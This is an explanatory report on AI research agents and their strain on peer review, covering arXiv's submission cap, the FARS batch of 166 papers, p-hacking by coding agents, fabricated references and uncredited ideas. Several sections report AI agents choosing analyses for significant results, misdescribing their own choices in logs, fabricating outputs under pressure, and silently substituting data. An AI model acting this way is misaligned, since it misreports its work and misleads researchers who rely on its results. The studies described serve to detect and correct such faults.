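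Reviewers need enough material to think critically about, however. The two workshop reviewers whose reviews are public missed the overlap between the training and test data, which was discovered only in the code. Gurevych's advice would be easier to follow if reviewers routinely received the code and the experimental records, and had time to read them.

Sachs also recalls that independent testers compared the 2024 version's work to that of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline". Schneider's comparison to a mediocre graduate student suggests some progress in a year and a half, although the two remarks are about different tests and neither is a measurement. *Weekly Recap (April 2, 2026)*, a blog post on new research, similarly said that the output was not yet "threatening anyone's tenure case", but that the rise in the Automated Reviewer's scores with better models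 pointed to further improvement.

### What they expected to happen next

The people Scientific American interviewed mostly agreed about the near future. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, said that AI-written papers "are probably going to make things much worse". Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise the workshop that reviewed the three papers, thought that nobody could take away the ability to generate such papers and that the technology would only get better. Clune expected "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term, which peer review would have to deal with.

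Clune agrees with the organisers here, even though he has the most reason to play the problem down. If Schein is also right, banning such papers will not stop people from producing them, and conferences will have to decide how to handle those they receive. Sui's conference relies on authors to say how they used AI, which works only if most of them are honest.

Clune and Liakata disagreed about what comes next. Clune predicted that AI systems would become far better at science than people, who would act as curators while AI made the discoveries. He said The AI Scientist "marks the dawn of a new era of rapid scientific advances". Liakata instead expected "advanced human-agent interaction", with people scrutinising and contributing to the work. The workshop test fits her description better, since people chose the ideas and sorted the drafts, but Clune was talking about much stronger models than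 the test used.

In an article for The Conversation, which Social Science Space republished in May 2026, Sorin Krammer writes that the real change in AI's role in research came in late 2025, when the leading models became able to reason and plan reliably on their own. The workshop's reviewers had read The AI Scientist's papers months earlier.

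## Are AI-written papers overloading peer review?

AI has made it cheap to write a paper, but checking one still takes hours of an expert's time. Suppose someone uses The AI Scientist to write 100 papers at an estimated $140 each and submits them all to a conference. If three reviewers each spend four hours on every paper, reviewing this $14,000 batch takes 1,200 hours, or 30 full-time weeks for one person. Four hours is an assumption, and probably too low if reviewers are expected to check the code.

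The submitter pays for writing the papers, but reviewers, who are mostly unpaid, have to check them. If the conference accepts only five of the 100 papers, the submitter spends $2,800 and the reviewers spend 240 hours per acceptance. A submitter who needs publications might consider $2,800 a good price for one.

More computers can speed up the writing of papers, but a field cannot quickly add experts to review them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI tools for every stage of research, finds that throughout the process AI can often produce plausible work faster than it can show that the work is correct.

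### A real batch of 166 papers

A company called Analemma has come close to running this example for real. Its AI research agent, FARS (Fully Automated Research System), started work on 12 February 2026, according to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people can oversee such systems. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), its makers' own account, reports 166 papers in 417 hours at a cost of about $186,000, or one paper every two and a half hours at about $1,120 each. Other reports give the same number of papers and hours. Kong and colleagues cite 100 papers in 228 hours, which appears to be an earlier milestone in the same run. All these figures come from Analemma, but the company put the papers online with code and logs, so outsiders can check the count.

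People gave FARS nine topics in AI research to start from, and it chose other topics for 94 of the papers. Separate agents proposed ideas, planned the studies, ran the experiments on a cluster of 160 graphics processors, and wrote the papers. Nobody intervened while a project was running. Each proposal had to pass an automated check, but if it failed repeatedly, the system went ahead with the best draft.

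A FARS paper costs $1,120, eight times the estimate for The AI Scientist. Twelve hours of reviewing would cost the same if reviewers were paid about $93 an hour, so writing and reviewing are not far apart in cost. They differ much more in time. FARS wrote the whole batch of papers in a little over 17 days. To review them, Analemma advertised for volunteers and received 583 applications. It selected 88 people, of whom 55 delivered at least one review. In 23 days they produced 282 valid reviews, when three for every paper would have required 498. Only 47 papers got three reviews, and 26 got none.

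The reviewers mostly thought the papers were weak. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, the average rating was 3.17 and nobody gave more than a 6. Sixteen of the 140 reviewed papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. For 39 papers, at least one reviewer reported an integrity problem, such as invented references or results that could not be verified. If Analemma had sent the whole batch to a conference, reviewers would have spent about 2,000 hours on it, at four hours per review, and rejected most of the papers.

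Analemma submitted only a small subset of the papers to the preprint server arXiv, after people had checked them and labelled them as AI-generated. FARS therefore shows how fast one agent could fill a review queue, but it is not evidence that this has happened.

### What happened at arXiv

The clearest signs of overload come from arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and related fields post preprints. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic scholarly standards. This check is much lighter than peer review, so signs of overload at arXiv are only indirect evidence about journals and conferences.

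In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, almost double the 20,569 of September 2024, according to its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). They led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Since 1 October, each submitter may submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time. Previously, moderators limited only people who submitted far more than a person could plausibly write. Boboris calls the new limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out good practice with advanced AI tools.

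Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait for days or weeks. Gault also reports that arXiv is seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", dense AI-written papers, and "salami" papers, in which researchers slice one study into several articles.

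The cap followed three other restrictions within a year. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. Since May, authors who submit unchecked LLM output have risked a year's suspension, which CERN Courier (2026) described as a "one-strike rule". The Decoder pointed out that the restriction on review and position papers makes arXiv rely more on outside peer review as a filter. This restriction saves moderators time partly by moving the work to journals and conferences.

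Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that submissions rose again in October, the first month under the cap, to a record 42,152. At two papers each, that total required at least 21,076 submitters, so a small group of very prolific people cannot account for the record, although they may well cause much of the moderators' trouble. Some groups may also be getting round the cap. The science blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the cap applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

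One month is too short to judge the cap. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived in October without it, and it could have kept out some of the worst submissions even as the total grew.

Avasthi (2026), who wrote her post with help from the AI model Claude, objects to the cap in principle. She argues that it ties the amount of science entering the record to the time volunteers have, when researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit. Her objection is fair for a researcher with three sound results in a month, because the cap treats good and bad papers alike. But without a limit, the delays fall on everyone else who submits. A better rule would have to identify weak papers without using much of the moderators' time, and arXiv says it needs time to improve its tools for that.

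### Conferences are growing too

Conferences do carry out full peer review, and their submissions have also risen steeply. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a post by the user root on a forum about peer review in computer science, puts submissions to ICLR 2026 at 19,797, up 70% from 11,672 a year earlier. Another post by root, which summarises the organisers' reports, gives 21,575 submissions to the main programme of NeurIPS 2025, up from 9,467 in 2020.

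| | Earlier count | Later count | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, September | 9,869 (2016) | 20,569 (2024) | 10% |
| arXiv, September | 20,569 (2024) | 40,363 (2026) | 40% |
| NeurIPS, main programme | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 18% |
| ICLR | 11,672 (2025) | 19,797 (2026) | 70% |

If three reviewers each spent four hours on every paper, ICLR's 8,125 additional submissions would have required 97,500 more hours of reviewing than the year before.

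Finding people to do such work is hard. NeurIPS (2026) invited 1,021 reviewers for its 2026 workshop proposals, mostly people it had rated highly in the past, and recruited 353. They had to assess 477 proposals, which the organisers call a significant increase on 2025. Although these weren't research papers, NeurIPS reacted much as arXiv did, by limiting each person to two proposals as an organiser.

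### How much of the growth is due to AI?

Papers by AI research agents are only one possible source of the increase. Researchers also use LLMs to write up their own studies faster, and the field was growing long before LLMs could write a paper. Attendance at NeurIPS rose from 1,354 in 2010 to 8,008 in 2017, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet.

If submissions had kept growing at the 2016–2024 rate, arXiv would have received roughly 24,700 in September 2026. It received almost 15,700 more than that, so about 39% of that month's submissions were above the earlier trend. The number of AI-written papers could be higher or lower than this excess, because some of the excess may come from people moving into a booming field, and some AI-written papers are surely among the 24,700.

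The field of AI has boomed. Avasthi writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. Gault gives the sixfold figure for computer science as a whole, which is implausible. Unless other fields shrank, this would mean that computer science supplied less than a fifth of arXiv's submissions in 2024, when it was already arXiv's largest field.

Boboris gives better evidence that AI tools play a part, reporting that submissions per author are rising sharply across preprint servers in general. An influx of new researchers would raise total submissions but not submissions per author. But the increase per author could come from AI-conducted research, faster writing or splitting the same results into more papers, and the counts don't distinguish between these.

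AI-assisted writing is probably a much larger factor than AI-conducted research. A system working at FARS's pace would write about 287 papers in a month, so producing the excess of 15,700 would take about 55 such systems. That would cost $17.6 million a month at FARS's prices, and $2.2 million even at $140 a paper, while help with writing costs a researcher next to nothing. The timing also suggests that writing help is the larger factor. ICLR's 70% jump was public by mid-October 2025, before the improvement in AI models late that year that Krammer regards as the real change.

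NeurIPS has published one of the few direct figures on AI-written text. Its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view, required people to write most of the final text. In June, NeurIPS explained that the organisers had decided to request evidence of substantial human work for 123 submissions, 12.7% of the total. Some authors may have been able to provide it, and other AI-written papers may have escaped notice. The share is also a poor guide to ordinary research papers, because an LLM can write a position paper without running experiments.

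Submission counts also don't measure the number of different papers. Authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it needs new reviewers, and the same paper may also be on arXiv. If reviewers became stricter, resubmissions could increase their workload even if nobody wrote anything new.

### Can AI take some of the work off reviewers?

AI tools could also reduce reviewers' workload. In the earlier example of 1,000 submissions, 300 of them good, the Automated Reviewer would reject 387. If no person read those papers, reviewers would save 4,644 of their 12,000 hours.

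If human reviewers then assessed the remaining papers with their usual error rates, the conference would accept about 120 good papers and 62 bad ones, compared with 144 and 119 without the screening. This assumes that people and software make their mistakes independently. In practice, fluent writing may well lead both to misjudge the same papers, in which case the screening would keep out fewer of the bad papers that people miss.

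Tang and colleagues had an LLM-based system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score 165 of the AI-generated FARS papers. Its scores averaged 5.00, while the papers that people reviewed averaged 3.23. Yet it recommended a smaller share for acceptance, giving only 1.8% of the papers a 6 or more, while 11.4% of those reviewed by people averaged at least 6. A conference therefore could not simply substitute its scores for human ones. *AIMC* describes a tool that helps people choose which AI-generated papers most need expert attention, and tests it on 103 of the FARS papers using review scores from the same automated reviewer.

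Reviewers reported using an LLM in 74.5% of the FARS reviews, mainly to polish the language or summarise. This probably made the reviews quicker to write, but Tang and colleagues did not measure the time saved, and the reviewers still had to judge the science.

AI should be more useful for checks that have a definite answer. Kong and colleagues find that it does best on structured tasks whose results can be checked externally. In reviewing, such tasks would include confirming that a cited paper exists or that the numbers in a table match the experimental logs. Tang and colleagues recruited human reviewers partly because current automated reviewers are not designed to catch invented references or methods that differ from the code. The FARS reviewers could look for these faults because they had the code, logs and raw data. Automated reviewers would need the same material, so authors would have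 to submit it with the paper.

Kong and colleagues also warn that automated reviews can be lenient and open to manipulation. If a conference screened papers with a publicly available automated reviewer, an author with an AI research agent could run the same program before submitting and revise the paper until it passed.

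## Can AI-conducted studies be trusted, and do they credit their sources?

An AI research agent can p-hack by trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, much as an author can select for a favorable verdict by revising a paper until an automated reviewer accepts it. People p-hacked long before LLMs existed, but an agent can do far more of it because each additional analysis takes seconds. It can also happen without anyone meaning to cheat.

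### The arithmetic of p-hacking by machine

An agent that runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a dataset with no real effects has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, of getting at least one false positive. Across 100 such datasets, it would get at least one false positive in about 64. If it wrote a paper on each of those and dropped the rest, the main finding of every paper would be false. With 60 tests per dataset, about 95 of the 100 datasets would yield a false finding.

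Real analyses of one dataset overlap. For example, an agent might test the same outcome with and without adjusting for age. Twenty overlapping tests carry a smaller risk of a false positive than 20 independent ones, but agents can run many more analyses than people do. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents that write and run their own analysis code whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 teams of social scientists had already studied with the same data. Anthropic's Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16.

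The simplest remedy is to specify the analysis before the agent sees the data. If the plan names one outcome, one sample and one test, about five of the 100 datasets, rather than 64, give a false positive.

A researcher who needs all 20 tests can correct for their number. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result needs a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less. The chance of at least one false positive is then $1 - 0.9975^{20}$, or about 4.9%. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer real effects. Both methods can still miss a real effect with a p-value of 0.01, and they work only if the researcher counts every test.

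### What agents do when asked for a finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often current agents p-hack. They simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, each measured twice. The prompt asked the agent to explore the data and give a team one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. Four agents each analysed about 100 such datasets. The last column below, calculated from the formula above, gives the number of independent tests that would produce the same rate.

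| Agent | Datasets with a "significant" finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 98% | 76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54% | 15 |

The tests themselves were sound. When the researchers ran analyses that Luna had written for this kind of data on fresh datasets with no effect, only 4.1–5.9% came out significant, about what a 5% test should give. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results. Luna did the same with data from three published economics experiments after the researchers had shuffled the treatment or added an imaginary one. It reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets.

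The prompt invited this, because a team that needs a compelling finding puts pressure on whoever does the analysis, although a busy researcher might well type such a request. The same models behaved differently elsewhere. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 data from a famous minimum-wage study and asked for the most statistically compelling result, it declined to lead with the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks". Its choice of analysis did not depend measurably on the results. So a model's good behaviour on one task is little evidence of how it will behave on the next.

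Readers also cannot rely on what an agent writes about its own conduct. In a test with survey data on immigration, Luna ran the same regression on six outcomes. It described the extra regressions in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", but then picked one of the six outcomes because that one had "the clearest negative estimate".

Agents sometimes correct for multiple tests without being asked. On the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the headline result, and only 7–25% of the reports on significant findings gave it in the opening. Someone who reads only the top of such a report will usually believe the false finding.

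More fundamentally, the corrections cover only the tests the agent happened to run, but a valid correction also has to cover the tests it would have run on different data. In the minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests, and Holm's correction raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the researchers reran Sol on random subsamples of the restaurants in the study, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so whether the finding survives correction depends on how many other tests the agent ran.

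Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that uses something no human analyst offers: an agent can forget what it did and start again. They rerun it many times on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Then they multiply the p-value by

$$\lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis} \mid \text{result at least as significant})}{\Pr(\text{agent picks this analysis})}.$$

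If the agent ignores the results when it chooses an analysis, $\lambda$ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. In the immigration example, Luna picked the same analysis in 79 of 500 samples where the result looked at least as strong as in the full data, and in 32 of 500 where it looked weaker. That gives a $\lambda$ of 2.42, which raises the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding is still significant but by a smaller margin.

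On the simulated trials, this method cut Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it required 640 reruns per dataset. It also misses real effects. When the researchers added a true rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected it in 79% of datasets, while the rerun method (with 240 reruns) detected it in about half. Researchers who know beforehand what to test are therefore better off fixing the analysis and skipping the reruns. If the agent has to explore, it can explore half the data and then run its chosen analysis once on the other half, which takes less computation than the reruns. The result on fresh datasets suggests that this long-established technique, called sample splitting, would work here, though a test on half the data is less likely to detect a real effect.

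A plan fixed in advance should also specify which results would count as support for the hypothesis. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs with a neutral prompt. When told to look for supporting results, it reached that conclusion in 90% of runs, though its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion, and a check of its numbers would have found nothing wrong.

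Pressure of this kind can also lead agents to fabricate results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes a test in which researchers nudged two agents to match a published result. The agents had correctly judged that one analysis could not be completed, but under the new prompt they made up plausible outputs for it, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper. Their overall accuracy did not fall, and Codex's rose from 62% to 74% of tasks, so an average score would not have revealed the fabrication.

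### What the finished paper hides

Most AI-conducted research so far has been in machine learning, where papers more often compare accuracy scores than p-values. In that field, the equivalent of p-hacking is choosing the datasets, measures or program versions that make a method look good. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested for this in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second, template-free version of The AI Scientist. Undark reported on this work two months before the editorial.

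The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in any model's training data. A program has to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". Because the researchers controlled the rules and the data, they knew what honest results would look like. They looked for four faults.

**Favourable choice of datasets.** The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and ranged from easy to extremely hard. Without any other information, The AI Scientist chose evenly, and 18% of its picks were from the easiest group. When the list also showed the best previous score on each dataset, which revealed its difficulty, that share rose to 47%. Agent Laboratory showed no such preference. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't make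 the results look better.

**Peeking at test data.** Machine-learning researchers train a program on one part of the data, use a second to choose between versions, and keep a third, the test set, for a single final measurement. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so a program that had not used the test set beforehand could score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither The AI Scientist nor Agent Laboratory peeked at the test set. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported accuracies between 97% and 100% because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. It apparently did so because these were easier to process, and it did not always disclose the change in its papers. Agent Laboratory also replaced the data twice and did not disclose it either time.

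**Misuse of measures.** Neither system deliberately picked the more flattering of two equally valid accuracy measures. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first. In 16 of 40 runs, The AI Scientist reported neither measure and used its own instead.

**Selection on test results** is the problem closest to p-hacking, and the evidence for it is the clearest. Both systems run several experiments and then choose which to take further. The researchers gave each system's selector five finished experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. A selector that ignored the test scores would have chosen as before. The AI Scientist instead chose the original top experiment in 31.5% of trials, down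 from 82%, and the original bottom one in 49%, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory's choices shifted the same way, but less (from 78.5% to 43.5%, and from 1% to 10%).

The reversed scores were artificial, so this test shows what the selectors respond to but not how much this response inflates the scores in real papers. The finding is consistent with the design of The AI Scientist, in which an LLM picks the best attempt at each stage partly by its results.

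Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without, so guessing would have been right half the time. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand. The auditor was an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of the whole process.

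| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable choice of datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Peeking at test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did about as well as chance when given only the paper. That result is the strongest argument for requiring authors to submit logs and code, as Luo and colleagues recommend. It also excuses the workshop reviewers who missed the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist's paper, since nothing in the text revealed it.

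An accuracy of 74% is still too low for automatic rejections. The auditor flagged 78% of the faulty projects but also 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had a fault, it would flag about 78 of those and 270 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. A person would have to check each one. Newer models may do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which dates from the first half of 2025, but they would still depend on authors to submit complete and genuine logs.

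### From obvious faults to hidden ones

The faults were much easier to see in the first version of The AI Scientist. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), the independent testers who compared its work to an unmotivated undergraduate's, describe their test in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A bachelor's student set it up with GPT-4o and wrote the starting program that this version needed. The researchers supplied two ideas, and the system added ten.

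Five of the 12 experiments failed because the system could not repair its own code. Others ran but tested the wrong thing. One was supposed to compare four settings of a method but kept the setting at 2 throughout. Its paper presented the method as better than the standard one, which the system had never rerun. In another, the system claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had risen.

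The system rated all 12 ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, an established technique for training models in small steps, and the researchers had taken another from recently published work. They attributed these errors to the system's literature search, which matched keywords but did not identify what the papers it found were about.

Seven experiments led to manuscripts, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. The typical paper cited five works, and only five of the 34 references across the seven papers were from 2020 or later. One paper still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The built-in reviewer rejected all seven but missed the worst problems. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four that a conference had accepted, so it was far stricter than the lenient Automated Reviewer in the Nature paper.

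Beel and colleagues tested the system in one field, with one small dataset and one model, and a better starting program might have produced better papers. They were also impressed by the system, whose manuscripts cost about $6 each and took 3.5 hours of human work, not counting installation. They expected later versions to overcome the technical faults.

To some extent that has happened. The template-free version writes its own starting program, explores many variants and checks its figures. Kong and colleagues describe a newer system, ARIS, that removes claims its experiments do not support. In one overnight run, it raised a draft's score from 5.0 to 7.5 by reviewing and revising its own work. The most recent agents also rarely make basic mistakes in a standard analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol check almost 3,000 of Luna's minimum-wage analyses, and it rated 98.5% of them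 methodologically sound. The checker and the agent come from the same company, but a second check by Claude Opus 5.5 raised the figure to 99.5%.

Luna favoured significant results in these same analyses. A sound analysis can still mislead if the agent chose it for the result it gave. Better models have mostly removed the errors that an attentive reader would notice, leaving those in the choices behind the paper.

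AI handles open-ended research less well than a regression on a tidy dataset. Kong and colleagues, who cover work up to June 2026, conclude that even the leading models still fabricate results under pressure, miss hidden errors and judge novelty unreliably. The integrity problems that reviewers reported in the FARS papers support this conclusion.

### References to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references are easy to check, yet more of them are getting into print. The largest audit of published work so far appeared in The Lancet in May 2026 and covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), it found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

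Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit, gave more details in 林姿辰 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for the Chinese press. In a 2025 cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated, with the names of real experts in the field and plausible dates. Review articles had 57% more fabricated references per paper than other articles, which is worrying because doctors' guidelines draw on reviews. When the team checked, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been corrected or retracted.

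Topaz became interested in the problem after a journal editor found a reference that did not exist in a commentary he had polished with a chatbot, even though he had checked the references himself.

Hallucinated references are more common in computational linguistics, whose researchers know LLMs better than most. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated reference at three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from EMNLP 2025. The share of papers affected at the three conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The 2025 figure is about 12 times the biomedical rate for the same year, although the two audits used different methods.

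*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 across three preprint servers and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. The researchers counted references that they could not match to any known work and subtracted the share that was already unmatched before LLMs came into use. They did not check each reference individually. Their estimate doesn't contradict the much smaller Lancet figure, which counts individual references that the auditors identified as fabricated.

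Automatic counts of fabricated references need care because programs can mistake ordinary errors for fabrications. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Arnold, Camp and colleagues (2026) checked 464 suspicious references in computing education research by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated. Even so, the number at the field's main conference rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Programs can also miss fabricated references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), a second audit of 50 survey papers on AI, found 13 fabricated references, all in four of the papers. The first version of the audit had failed to extract any references from three of those four.

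The rise coincides with the spread of LLMs, but Topaz told 林 that the audit did not establish its cause. He also blames paper mills and journals that do not check references. Presumably, people who used an LLM for help with writing produced most of the affected papers, so these counts are weak evidence about AI-conducted research. An agent that takes its references from a database, as The AI Scientist does, has fewer chances to invent them, though its makers still list inaccurate citations among its faults.

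Checking that references exist is also a minimal test. A journal could look up every cited title automatically and remove most of the fabrications, but this would not reveal works that the author should have cited and did not.

### Ideas without credit

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 LLM-generated research documents. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate how novel such ideas seemed. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. None of the 12 acknowledged its source, and automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching them.

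The change in instructions probably matters a lot. An expert who asks "does this seem new?" relies on memory, and an old idea fluently described in new words can seem new. Finding the source requires a search, which a reviewer with many papers to review may not have time to do.

Beel and colleagues gave The AI Scientist two ideas, one of which was "e-fold cross-validation", a way of testing a model with fewer repetitions. The system wrote a whole manuscript on this idea but cited none of the papers available on Semantic Scholar that used exactly that name. A reader of the manuscript would not have learned who had the idea first, though the system can't be accused of stealing it, since its users supplied it.

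Whether any of this is plagiarism depends on the definition. *The Robots are Here* (2023), a report on AI in computing education, defines plagiarism as using other people's work without proper attribution. It argues that AI output does not plagiarize the authors in the training data, because the model creates something *based on* their work, except in the rare cases when it reproduces someone's work exactly. By that standard, most of the 12 documents would probably not count as plagiarism, since they reused methods in new words.

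The exception is too narrow for research. If a scientist read a colleague's paper, described the same method in different words and claimed it as new, few people would accept that the wording made it original. The colleague would lose credit for the idea. The report mainly concerned students' coursework, where teachers care more about who did the writing.

*Charting the Future of Scholarly Knowledge with AI* (2025) takes a stricter line on a different offence, passing off a machine's writing as one's own. It says that a manuscript with substantial AI-generated text may amount to plagiarism or misconduct if the author neither cites nor discloses the AI. An author could satisfy this rule by disclosing the AI and still publish someone else's idea without credit. However, the paper also holds researchers responsible for checking that AI-generated content is original, which comes closer to the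 problem that Gupta and Pruthi found.

Intent is harder to establish. Two scientists can have the same idea independently, and a person accused of copying can say they never read the earlier paper. An LLM has trained on a vast amount of published research, and usually nobody can tell whether it reassembled a method from a particular paper or arrived at it some other way. The user may never have heard of the original author, so deliberate theft is unlikely in many cases, but the author still goes uncredited.

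Under any of these definitions, the practical course for an author with an AI-generated idea is to search for the method as well as the keywords, and cite what turns up. The AI Scientist's own novelty check cannot replace that search, because it classified all 12 ideas in Beel and colleagues' test as new.

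## What could AI research agents do to scientists' training and choice of questions?

A field that has drifted towards the questions AI handles best is much harder to correct than a missing citation. The largest study of whether AI narrows research is Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, a preprint that Nature published in early 2026. It covers 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than those that did not.

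The study covers AI tools in general, not AI research agents. The papers it examined date from 1980 to 2025, and their most common AI methods include older pattern-recognition techniques and neural networks that process images. Agents such as The AI Scientist appeared only at the end of that period.

### How Hao and colleagues measured the narrowing

The team took papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from OpenAlex, a public database of research. It left out computer science and mathematics, where most AI papers develop AI methods rather than apply them. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts. Experts labelled 1,320 papers, and BERT's F1 score against their labels was 0.875. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. A scientist who polished a paper with ChatGPT but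 did not mention it in the abstract would count as a non-user.

Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier on average.

To measure the range of topics, the researchers used another language model to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, so that papers on related subjects became nearby points in space. In each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random. For each sample they found the average position, $\mathbf{c}$, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

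$$KE = \max_{i} \lVert \mathbf{p}_i - \mathbf{c} \rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{p}_i$ is the position of paper $i$, and $KE$ stands for "knowledge extent". After 1,000 such draws, the median $KE$ for AI papers was 4.63% smaller than for the others. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The measure depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, but a second measure, based on how evenly the papers were spread, gave a result in the same direction.

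The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline over time. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, nevertheless describes it as a shrinking of the range of topics under investigation, and the study's own abstract uses similar words. Adding a small number of narrow papers to the literature does not remove other topics from it. Science as a whole becomes narrower only if AI draws researchers away from subjects they would otherwise have studied, which this comparison does not measure.

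The other headline figure, a 22% fall in "engagement", also compares AI with non-AI work. Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same earlier work also cite each other. If 10 papers cite the same work, they form 45 pairs, and if nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%. A figure 22% lower would mean about seven linked pairs. Hao and colleagues describe this pattern as "lonely crowds", in which many researchers work on the same popular result without building on one another's papers.

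These results are all correlations, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect. AI works best where data are plentiful, and the team found that the availability of data, unlike funding priorities, helped to explain which topics attracted AI. The tools may have drawn scientists to those topics, or scientists already working on them may have been the first to find the tools useful. Productive scientists may also adopt new methods sooner, but this is less likely to explain the gains in papers and citations, which persisted when the team compared people with similar early careers.

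Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for a decline in topic diversity by measuring how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, diversity barely changed after 2022. In computer science, it fell almost steadily from 2015, long before ChatGPT, as the field concentrated on deep learning. Much of the apparent sharp decline in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard statements about licensing and authors' roles, and the decline became much smaller when the team removed 105 such phrases.

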